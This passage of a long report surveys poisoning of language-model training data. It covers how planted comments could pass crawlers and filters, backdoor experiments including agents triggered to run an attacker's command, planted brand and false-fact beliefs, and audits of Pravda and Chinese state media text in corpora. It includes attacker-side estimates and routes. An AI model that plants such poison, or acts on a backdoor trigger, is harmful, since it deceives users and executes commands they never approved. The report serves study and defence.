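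Ettinger and colleagues repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in Olmo 3's training mix, so a comment on one of those pages would also appear several times.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the third row, which combines two choices by the attacker. The figures for spam controls and repeat visits are only illustrations, because nobody has measured them for this purpose.

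| Assumption | Effect on the risk | Attempts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 186,000 |
| Attacker tries only pages with comments | Raises it | 6,300 |
| Attacker tries only English pages with comments | Raises it | 2,600 |
| Only 23% of comment pages are open without an account | Lowers it | 820,000 |
| Crawler returns to half of the pages | Lowers it | 370,000 |
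| Sites stop nine in ten planted comments | Lowers it | 1.9 million |

A realistic attacker would choose pages carefully and still lose many comments to spam controls. If the attacker posts only on English pages with open comment forms, sites block nine in ten comments, and the crawler returns to half of the pages, the attacker would need about 51,000 attempts. By comparison, the Chinese promotional network that Tang and colleagues mapped had published more than 466,000 articles. If sites blocked 999 in 1,000 comments, the attacker would need about five million attempts. The plausibility of this route therefore depends mainly on how well ordinary websites block comment spam.

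Different pipelines could shift the estimate either way. AI companies may use stricter filters and their own crawlers, which may pick up comments that Common Crawl misses if they run scripts. A developer who wants text in many languages would not apply the English filters. Without them, the inclusion probability rises to about 0.33%, although filters for other languages might remove more or fewer pages. Graf and colleagues also warn that an attacker can more easily fill a large share of the available text when a language has few web pages.

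### Repeating the estimate for another corpus

A developer can measure most of these probabilities directly, without posting anything online:

1. Choose one route, such as comments, forum posts or wiki edits. Take a random sample of pages from the developer's own crawl and count how many accept text by that route.
2. Insert harmless text with a unique marker into saved copies of those pages, in the place where a stranger's text would appear. Vary the wording so that the removal of duplicates doesn't treat all the insertions as copies.
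3. Run the pages through the actual pipeline and count the markers after every stage. If the developer uses a model to rewrite pages before training, check whether the meaning survives, because the marker may not.
4. Multiply the probabilities, then divide the number of documents an attacker would need by the result.
5. Repeat the calculation for the pages an attacker would be most likely to choose, and try high and low values for anything the test can't measure, such as spam controls.

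The sample has to be large enough for some pages to get through the whole pipeline. With the probabilities that Graf and colleagues found, a test on 1,000 random pages would probably leave one or two pages, or none, and finding none would not show that planted text can't reach the corpus this way. Starting with 1,000 pages that already have comments would leave about 40, enough for a rough estimate. The developer would still need a larger random sample to find out how common pages with comments are, but counting them takes much less work than running every page through the pipeline.

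## Estimating how much poisoned text changes a model

How much text an attacker needs to plant depends on the goal. Other text in the corpus contradicts Rosamund's fertiliser claim, but none opposes a backdoor's trigger phrase. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to interfere with much of what it learns.

Estimates also depend on how researchers count the poisoned text. Many report a poison rate, the share of training tokens that an attacker planted. A rate of 0.001% means 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in a corpus of 10 billion, but 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion. A larger corpus is harder to poison if an attack needs a fixed rate, but it may be easier to poison if the attack needs a fixed number of documents, because it draws on more pages where the attacker can plant text.

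### The 250-document backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested which of these is true by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights) on training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained every configuration three times.

The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so random words score higher than normal sentences. An increase of 50 was enough for the text to degrade noticeably.

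The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest.

The minimum number of poisoned documents needed is probably not far below 250. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents, the smallest model did not begin producing gibberish until about three-quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose about half as much as that of the larger models. With 500 documents, models of all four sizes changed at about the same stage, between a fifth and a little over half of the way through training.

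More clean text didn't protect the larger models, probably because none of it mentioned the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The result held across training sets that varied 43-fold in size, but Olmo 3's final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 23 times the size of the largest one tested. Applying the 250-document figure to a corpus that large is therefore plausible, but it is an extrapolation.

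In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. However, the model needed more examples when many were in the same batch, the group of texts it processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters. If so, 250 scattered pages would affect the model more than one page 250 times as long. But Anthropic remarks that an attacker sure of getting one page into a corpus could simply make it longer. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether one long page works as well as many short ones.

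Gibberish is also one of the easiest behaviours to plant. The researchers taught existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, but they did it by poisoning fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely reach. They didn't plant a harmful behaviour during pretraining, train a model larger than 13 billion parameters, or check whether the gibberish survived post-training.

### Making a model prefer one brand

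Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation on five smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

Each test used a new question and two answers that were identical except that the names were swapped, such as "Rosamund works better than Greenacre" and "Greenacre works better than Rosamund". The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, rather than asking it for a recommendation. The score is how often the answer favoring the attacker's choice had the higher probability, averaged over 20 new questions for each pair of rivals. A model with no bias toward either name would score about 50%.

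The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.001% comes to 520,000 tokens. That is roughly 10,000 planted questions and answers of about 50 tokens each, the length of a short comment. The table shows how far each poison rate raised the score above that of a clean model of the same size.

| Poison rate | Planted tokens | Equivalent in short comments | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after post-training (points) |
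|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 100,000 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 1 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lowest dose contained only slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but about 40 times as many items. For someone posting comments, more items mean more work. If a comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, placing 10,000 takes around 250,000 attempts, compared with about 6,300 for 250. The effect was also much weaker than that of a working backdoor. The base model's score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, and a hundred times as much text added only another eight points.

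These 10,000 comments repeated 40 questions and answers for each pair of rivals. At the lowest dose, Graf and colleagues used each question and answer about 260 times. A real campaign that repeated itself so often would be easier to notice and might lose text to duplicate removal. Varied comments might also work better, since Slocum, Minder and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that variety in the training documents made models apply a planted fact more widely.

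Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web pages before training, which removes gibberish more reliably than belief manipulation. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted brand claims.

Although they report their doses as rates, their base-model results seem to depend more on the amount of planted text. This comparison uses two of their models:

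| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Shift in base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | 2.84 million | 17.6 |

The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text, yet about the same amount of planted text changed it about as much. Clean text therefore diluted the brand claims very little. This may be because few web pages directly compare Citroën with Renault, or because the larger model learned more from each example. A claim that many pages contradict may not behave the same way.

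### False facts and medical misinformation

Well-established facts seem much harder to displace. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers continued pretraining existing models on a mixture of true and false statements. In one example, a model learned to answer "ball" where the correct answer was "puck". At a poison ratio of 10%, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and it passed 55% only at ratios of 90% or more. The models' answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then flip suddenly, so a test partway through training could be falsely reassuring.

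Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a finished assistant model with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents about it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used most of the facts in related tasks, and it usually defended the more plausible ones when another model argued against them.

Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A plausible lie is therefore likely to last longer than an absurd one. The figure of 40,000 documents per fact can't be used to estimate how many a pretraining attack would need, because half of this training text was about a single claim.

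The best-known experiment on harmful beliefs is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Researchers at New York University replaced part of the Pile, a public training corpus, with invented medical articles and found that replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that about 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to the study's supplement, a commercial chatbot produced 50,000 of the articles for less than $100.

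The researchers judged harm by having the models complete phrases such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks". These models hadn't gone through post-training, so the result is closer to Graf and colleagues' 11.2-point shift than to their 2.3-point one. The researchers put the articles directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past a crawler and filters.

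### General damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's ability to predict clean text. They trained poisoned and clean models in the same way and compared their perplexity. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results.

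The exponent a determines how much removing part of the poison reduces the damage. If a is 2, halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. If a is 0.5, a developer has to remove three-quarters of the poison to halve the damage.

Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate and the clean model has fully settled at its best solution. But in their language models, the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to the importance of rare examples. A learner that ignores extreme data is harder to poison but loses information that appears only in unusual examples, and this tradeoff can produce a fractional exponent.

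Halder and colleagues could solve this exactly only for a much simpler model, a form of linear regression. Its exponent is q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the number of variables and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. A lower q means more extreme values. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a filter that removed 90% of the poison would cut the damage by about 75% in the first case and 95% in the second. These percentages only illustrate how much the answer could vary, because the link to language models is still a hypothesis.

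An attacker who wants to stay hidden has less reason to damage a model's general quality. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and the harm appears in ordinary quality measurements. By contrast, the models poisoned with medical misinformation scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

### What survives post-training

Post-training often has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

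In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison planted in pretraining data survives later training. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks survived. These made the model produce gibberish, repeat a user's private text, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, did not survive safety training. The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poisoned.

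The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared after supervised fine-tuning alone. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, as in an ordinary comment, the largest model kept none of the shift.

Even the 2.3 points that remained at the lowest dose may be due to chance. The test had only 60 questions, so 2.3 points is between one and two questions. In the model with 709 million parameters, a dose of 0.01% left a larger shift (2.7 points) than a dose of 0.1% (0.9 points).

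Zhang and colleagues found that beliefs survived more post-training in larger models, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They tested 100 comparisons rather than three, so their finding depends less on particular brands. The two teams also used different post-training data, and either difference could have affected the results.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a much more dangerous backdoor that survived all three stages. They trained models to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and a trigger made the agents run an attacker's command. The poison was about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

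| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally in requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The backdoor was also weak immediately after pretraining and became strong only when supervised fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed the backdoor.

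Backdoors survived better in larger models here, while the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues trained into models survived less well in larger ones. A plausible explanation is that clean post-training data contains many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but no examples with the attacker's trigger. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two kinds of poison in the same models.

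Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses of the rare-trigger attack on the largest model. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as many documents, it did so on 0.8%, so chance clearly affected these results, which came from single training runs. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with 250 documents containing a similar amount of text in total. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor estimate for complicated actions, although a 1.4% rate could still be serious for an agent with millions of users.

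### Whether a poisoned model needs complete retraining

Graf and colleagues say that repairing a poisoned model may require complete retraining, which is more cautious than the common claim that it always does. Their own results show that complete retraining isn't always necessary. At the 0.1% rate, ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed 86% of the shift in their largest model. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor.

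Post-training can leave a backdoor intact. A naturally occurring trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on 92.7% after the other two stages, so the extra clean training did not make it less effective. Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on post-training to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus.

But that post-training was meant to produce a good agent, not to remove a known backdoor. A developer who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. One who knew about a false claim could fine-tune the model on accurate documents, since Slocum and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can replace what a large model learned in pretraining. Neither group tested such a repair on a model poisoned during pretraining, so we don't know how completely it would work.

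Finding out what to repair is the larger difficulty. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean model averaged 58.3%, so the poisoning was not detectable from these scores.

Complete retraining doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the new model will learn from the planted text again unless the developer first finds and removes it. In some cases, even searching the training text for the unwanted behaviour would fail. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They designed the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same principle.

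To fix a biased product recommendation, a developer should try targeted fine-tuning before paying for a new pretraining run. Retraining is easier to justify for a dangerous backdoor if the developer can identify the planted documents and can't show that a cheaper repair has worked. In the meantime, the developer can limit what an agent does, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

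### Measuring the effect on a particular model

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and test them after all training is finished. This would provide evidence about models too expensive for outside researchers to train. Such a test should probably include a belief as well as a backdoor, because the two responded so differently to post-training in the published results.

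It is also important to repeat the test with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues' rare trigger worked on an average of 10.5% of prompts across three runs, but on 20.0% in one of them. If a developer can afford only one large run, repeated runs on smaller models can at least show how much the results vary.

If the developer plans to release the model, invented brands would be safer than real ones for the belief test. But they would probably exaggerate the effect, because there is no genuine text about them to offset the planted claims.

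## Tracing known campaigns in training corpora

In the experiments on poisoned models, the researchers wrote and counted the poisoned text themselves. Outsiders investigating a real campaign have no such record, so they have to find the campaign's text among billions of documents and then check whether any model learned it.

### Activists who want to damage AI

Poison Fountain, which offers website owners faulty code to feed to crawlers, began in January 2026. Its founders write on its website that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the 250-document experiment inspired the project. But faulty code has no rare trigger phrase and competes with all the correct code in a corpus, so a few hundred bad files would probably achieve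 little. It is also unclear how many website owners have joined.

r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that opened in the same month, had about 46,000 members by August. They post absurd claims for AI systems to pick up, such as a US government ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. In June, one of their stories reached users of the search engine DuckDuckGo.

Vice President JD Vance and President Trump were both alive, but the story was that Vance had died of rabies and that Trump had followed on 7 June, after health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told him a bite from Vance would give him superpowers. One post, quoted in Gray (2026), *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, gave Vance's age as 205. A site called WKNA49 published the story in the style of a local news report. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short AI answers to searches, was telling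 users that Trump had died of rabies.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* described WKNA49 as an official news channel, so the site misled at least one journalist too. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

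Search Assist almost certainly found the story through retrieval. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that the feature scans the web for relevant content, writes an answer from it and links to one or two sources. The false answer also appeared within 18 days of the supposed death, too soon for a newly trained model to have learned the story. In *When the Internet Lies to AI*, the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand sees no evidence that the model's weights changed. The query in the example that circulated, "when did trump die of rabies", probably made the error more likely, because hardly any page except the hoax would answer it.

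The posts could still enter a later training corpus. The claim about Trump would be unlikely to mislead a model, because many later news reports contradict it. A developer can also drop everything from r/poisonai, whose name reveals its purpose, but copies on sites like WKNA49 are harder to find.

Reddit had not closed r/poisonai by August. A spokesperson told Gray that the company bans accounts and uses language models to detect coordinated fakery, but did not say why the forum was still open. Reddit may have left it open because the policy the spokesperson described prohibits AI-generated content that misleads people about real events, and r/poisonai's members may write their jokes themselves.

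Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly posting there to get their messages into chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of several hundred websites that republish material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels. Its operators have not announced their aims. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. The Finnish company CheckFirst links it to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Crimea. According to CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*, by early 2025 the network was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries.

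*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, attributes millions of pieces of propaganda to the network. DFRLab considers it "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. Researchers have also pointed to the sites' small human audience as a sign that the operators weren't seeking readers.

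That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. DFRLab dates the network to 2014, years before chatbots became popular, so it must have begun with another purpose. The network also gives sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik another way to reach countries that restrict them. The main English site has a sitemap, a file listing its pages for crawlers, which makes the site easier to archive. But ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps, to appear in search results.

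The network's material has also spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a joint investigation with CheckFirst in March 2025, found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Editors began adding them much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

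Those links don't show that the network's operators edited Wikipedia. DFRLab found similar biographies citing Pravda sites in several languages and took this as a sign of coordination, but independent editors writing about the same war would also produce similar articles. Some of the Ukrainian articles list Russian military losses and call the war an invasion, which a Russian propagandist would be unlikely to plant. Many editors probably used the sites as convenient sources of local news.

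An investigator who counts every mention of a Pravda site will include some of the campaign's critics. On X, 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to other people's posts, cited Pravda sites between late 2023 and early 2025, most of them to debunk a false claim. These notes were few compared with the promotional posts. CheckFirst collected 2,018 posts promoting the network's main site in little more than two months.

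### Searching a crawl by domain

The simplest way to trace a campaign is to look up its web addresses. Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it has saved, with the address and date of each. An investigator who knows a campaign's domains can count their pages in each crawl without downloading the crawl.

DFRLab traced the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl, which held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suggests that the crawler had begun to rate the site as more valuable. Judging by its sitemap, the site's total number of pages was growing even faster.

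The 40,000 Pravda pages would make up only 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion pages. Olmo 3's pipeline kept about 1.2% of the web documents it started with. At that rate, about 500 of the Pravda pages would reach the final mix, or perhaps 1,200 if we account for their being in English and so passing the language filter. The real number could be much lower, because deduplication would remove articles that the site had copied from elsewhere.

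At the average length of a web document, 1,200 pages would contain about a million tokens, twice the lowest dose that shifted a base model in the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues. But all the text in that dose compared the same two brands, while the Pravda pages cover many news stories. DFRLab predicts that the pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This effect is more plausible for an obscure claim that few other sites discuss than for the war as a whole. The count also leaves out the network's sites in other languages, some of which have much less competing text.

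The index can list a page even if the crawler didn't save its text. DFRLab also looked up sites belonging to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that Google's security researchers identified in 2024 as distributing state media under other names. Common Crawl had archived many of the pages, but the ones DFRLab opened contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run.

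This protection is accidental. A developer whose crawler runs scripts might collect the articles, and the sites' owners could put the text into the page code at any time. Press releases on the same sites were already in the page code, and Common Crawl saved them normally.

### Matching word sequences

Searching by domain finds only the sites the investigator already knows. To find copies of the text on other sites, the investigator has to search for its wording.

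In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media text in a training corpus. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned corpus built from Common Crawl.

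The comparison divides each document into overlapping sequences of five words. For two documents in which no sequence repeats, the similarity score is

s = k / √(m × n)

where k is the number of sequences they share, and m and n are the numbers of sequences in each. A score of 1 means that the sequences are identical, and 0 means that the documents have none in common. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, because a web page usually surrounds a copied article with menus and other text.

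Suppose Rosamund issues a 100-sequence press release about its fertiliser, and a gardening site copies half of it into a page with 400 sequences. The score is 50 divided by √(100 × 400), or 0.25, which counts as a match. If someone pastes the whole release into a forum thread with 10,000 sequences, the score is only 0.1, and the method misses it. A developer who expects copies inside long pages could first divide those pages into shorter pieces.

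Waight and colleagues matched more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains, so a search for those domains would have missed about 2.7 million of the documents. Some of the other sites may have reposted state articles, and others may have quoted official wording without attribution. A match shows only that text was probably copied from one document to the other, or into both from a common source.

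When Waight and colleagues searched for copied text from both sources in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state media as for Chinese Wikipedia. That is a large gap, especially as developers often treat Wikipedia as one of their best sources. The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia's site, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts state media text wherever it appears and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

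CulturaX is a filtered corpus, so these documents had already passed the kind of cleaning that removes most web pages. Their presence in it is therefore stronger evidence that they could reach a model than a count of pages in Common Crawl would be.

Matching depends on having the original texts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents an open collection of 118 million state media articles in many languages, which could serve as a reference set for other countries. But the method compares wording, so it will miss translations and thorough rewrites. The Pravda network relies heavily on machine translation, so its articles are hard to trace unless the investigator also has the translated versions.

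### Asking a model to complete a known text

Both methods require access to the crawl or the corpus, and most developers keep their corpora private. An investigator can sometimes test the model instead. If the model completes an article almost word for word from its opening, the article was probably in its training data.

Base models suit this test best, because an assistant may refuse, summarise or start a conversation instead of continuing the text. DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released openly. It gave the model the first sentence of each text. The table shows the results alongside what DFRLab found in Common Crawl. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation.

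| Text | In Common Crawl | Completed by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test properly |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages without article text | No |
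| Chinese state television press release on an Iraq War documentary | Readable on Glassbridge sites | Almost word for word |

A successful completion is good evidence that a text was in the training data if the text is hard to guess. The model also produced phone numbers and addresses from announcements by Glassbridge firms, which it could hardly have predicted from the opening words.

A failed completion proves much less than a successful one, because language models memorise only a small part of what they learn from, mostly passages that occur many times. Llama may have learned from the Doppelgänger pages without being able to recite them, or Meta's filters may have removed them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it doesn't establish DFRLab's conclusion that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising models.

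Waight and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text, and gave the models the first ten words of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length, was less than 0.4. This allowed for small differences, such as a changed punctuation mark.

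The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases. Stock phrases are easy to guess, so the researchers ran the same test on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models completed the state media phrases at least as often as these, even though an analysis of word patterns suggested that the state media phrases were less predictable. Newer models completed many more phrases of both kinds.

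The researchers chose the phrases most likely to produce a match. That makes sense for detecting whether the material was in the training data at all, but it means these percentages don't estimate how much state media the models have memorised.

### Whether training data is already compromised

The RT result supports the conclusion that Meta's training data included at least one false article from a Russian state broadcaster. This is narrower than DFRLab's claim that its audit shows "LLM training data has already been compromised". RT published the article openly in January 2023, and nothing suggests that RT wrote it for AI systems.

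It is also uncertain how the article reached Llama. DFRLab thinks the 17 copies of it in Common Crawl probably explain why the model memorised it. But a pipeline that removes duplicates might reduce those copies to one, and the model may have learned the article from other sites that reposted it. Similarly, the documentary press release appeared on PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so Llama could have learned it there instead of from a Glassbridge site.

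A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily endorse its claims when a user asks about them. A base model given the first sentence of an article about secret laboratories will tend to continue in the same style, whether or not the claims are true. After post-training, the same model might tell a user that the story is false. DFRLab didn't test this, so the audit doesn't show that the RT article changed the answers users get.

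For the Pravda network, the claim has even less support. DFRLab acknowledges that it couldn't test whether models have memorised Pravda text. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, and eleven months later Common Crawl still had only 37 pages from the English site. Olmo 3's web data probably contains little of the site either, because it ended in late 2024, just as Common Crawl began archiving the site in quantity. Training data from more recent crawls may contain much more.

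A better test would use a base model with a later cutoff. It would compare Pravda articles that Common Crawl had saved several times with similar articles that the network published after the cutoff, which the model can't have seen. If the model completed both groups equally often, it would be guessing. Outsiders need an open model for this, and DFRLab notes that few large base models are public. But any developer can run the test on its own model before post-training.

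### What state media does to a model's answers

Finding text in a corpus does not show whether the text changes the model. Waight and colleagues investigated this in the remaining four of their six studies.

In the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They gave each version the same English post-training, then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

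After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answers won almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the training had made no difference. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Asked "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

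An attacker might need fewer than 6,400 documents. The researchers saved the model after every 100 training steps of 64 documents each, so 6,400 was the first point at which they tested it. But the new text came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and nothing else diluted it. The same articles scattered through trillions of tokens would probably have much less effect. The 80% figure measures how often the answer became more favourable, not how much it changed.

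The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, but it also appeared in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which share some written characters with it. This difference between languages gave the researchers a way to look for the influence of state media in commercial models whose training they couldn't control. If Chinese state media had affected those models, the models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

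The fourth study found this pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which language the model had used. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers used AI judges to test three other models and found the same tendency. It was stronger in larger models; the figure was 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

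The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar, which suggests that ordinary users encounter the difference.

The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to more than 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the local-language answers were about the same or slightly less favourable. The trend also held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, but it didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the local government. They have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, with similar results.

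None of the last three studies proves that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and censorship removes criticism that would otherwise balance the corpus. In the third study, ordinary text also made Llama more favourable, which suggests that it accounts for part of the effect. Developers may also train their assistants less thoroughly in some languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations but argue that the influence of state media best explains all six together. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they found the text in a corpus and showed experimentally how it can affect a model, but for the other 37 countries they have only the correlation.

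### Influence without intent

Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers, and wrote many of the scripts before chatbots were widely used. Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The scripts spread because many newspapers print the same wording and state media seldom charge for access. Independent newspapers increasingly put their articles behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using them, which leaves state media with a larger share of the text that crawlers can collect.

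A state can apparently gain more this way than by building sites for crawlers. The 3.1 million matched documents in CulturaX are nearly 80 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl, and filtering would remove most of the Pravda pages. Now that governments can read about the effect, some may start to write for AI systems deliberately. Investigators would struggle to tell when that happened, because the text might look no different.

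Intent matters to a regulator who wants to punish a campaign, but text has the same effect on a model whatever its author intended. A developer who looks only for sites built to deceive AI will miss the larger source. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way. A filter that removed every government's standard phrases could therefore also remove accurate advice on when to vaccinate a child.

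## Testing chatbot answers for a campaign's influence

Outsiders can't inspect most training corpora, but they can question chatbots. Since March 2025, several groups have tested how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda and have reported rates from 5% to about 70%.

A chatbot's false answer can mislead readers whatever its source, but it is weak evidence of poisoned training data because the chatbot may have found the claim through a web search. DuckDuckGo's assistant did this with the story that Trump had died of rabies.

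### Five audits with conflicting results

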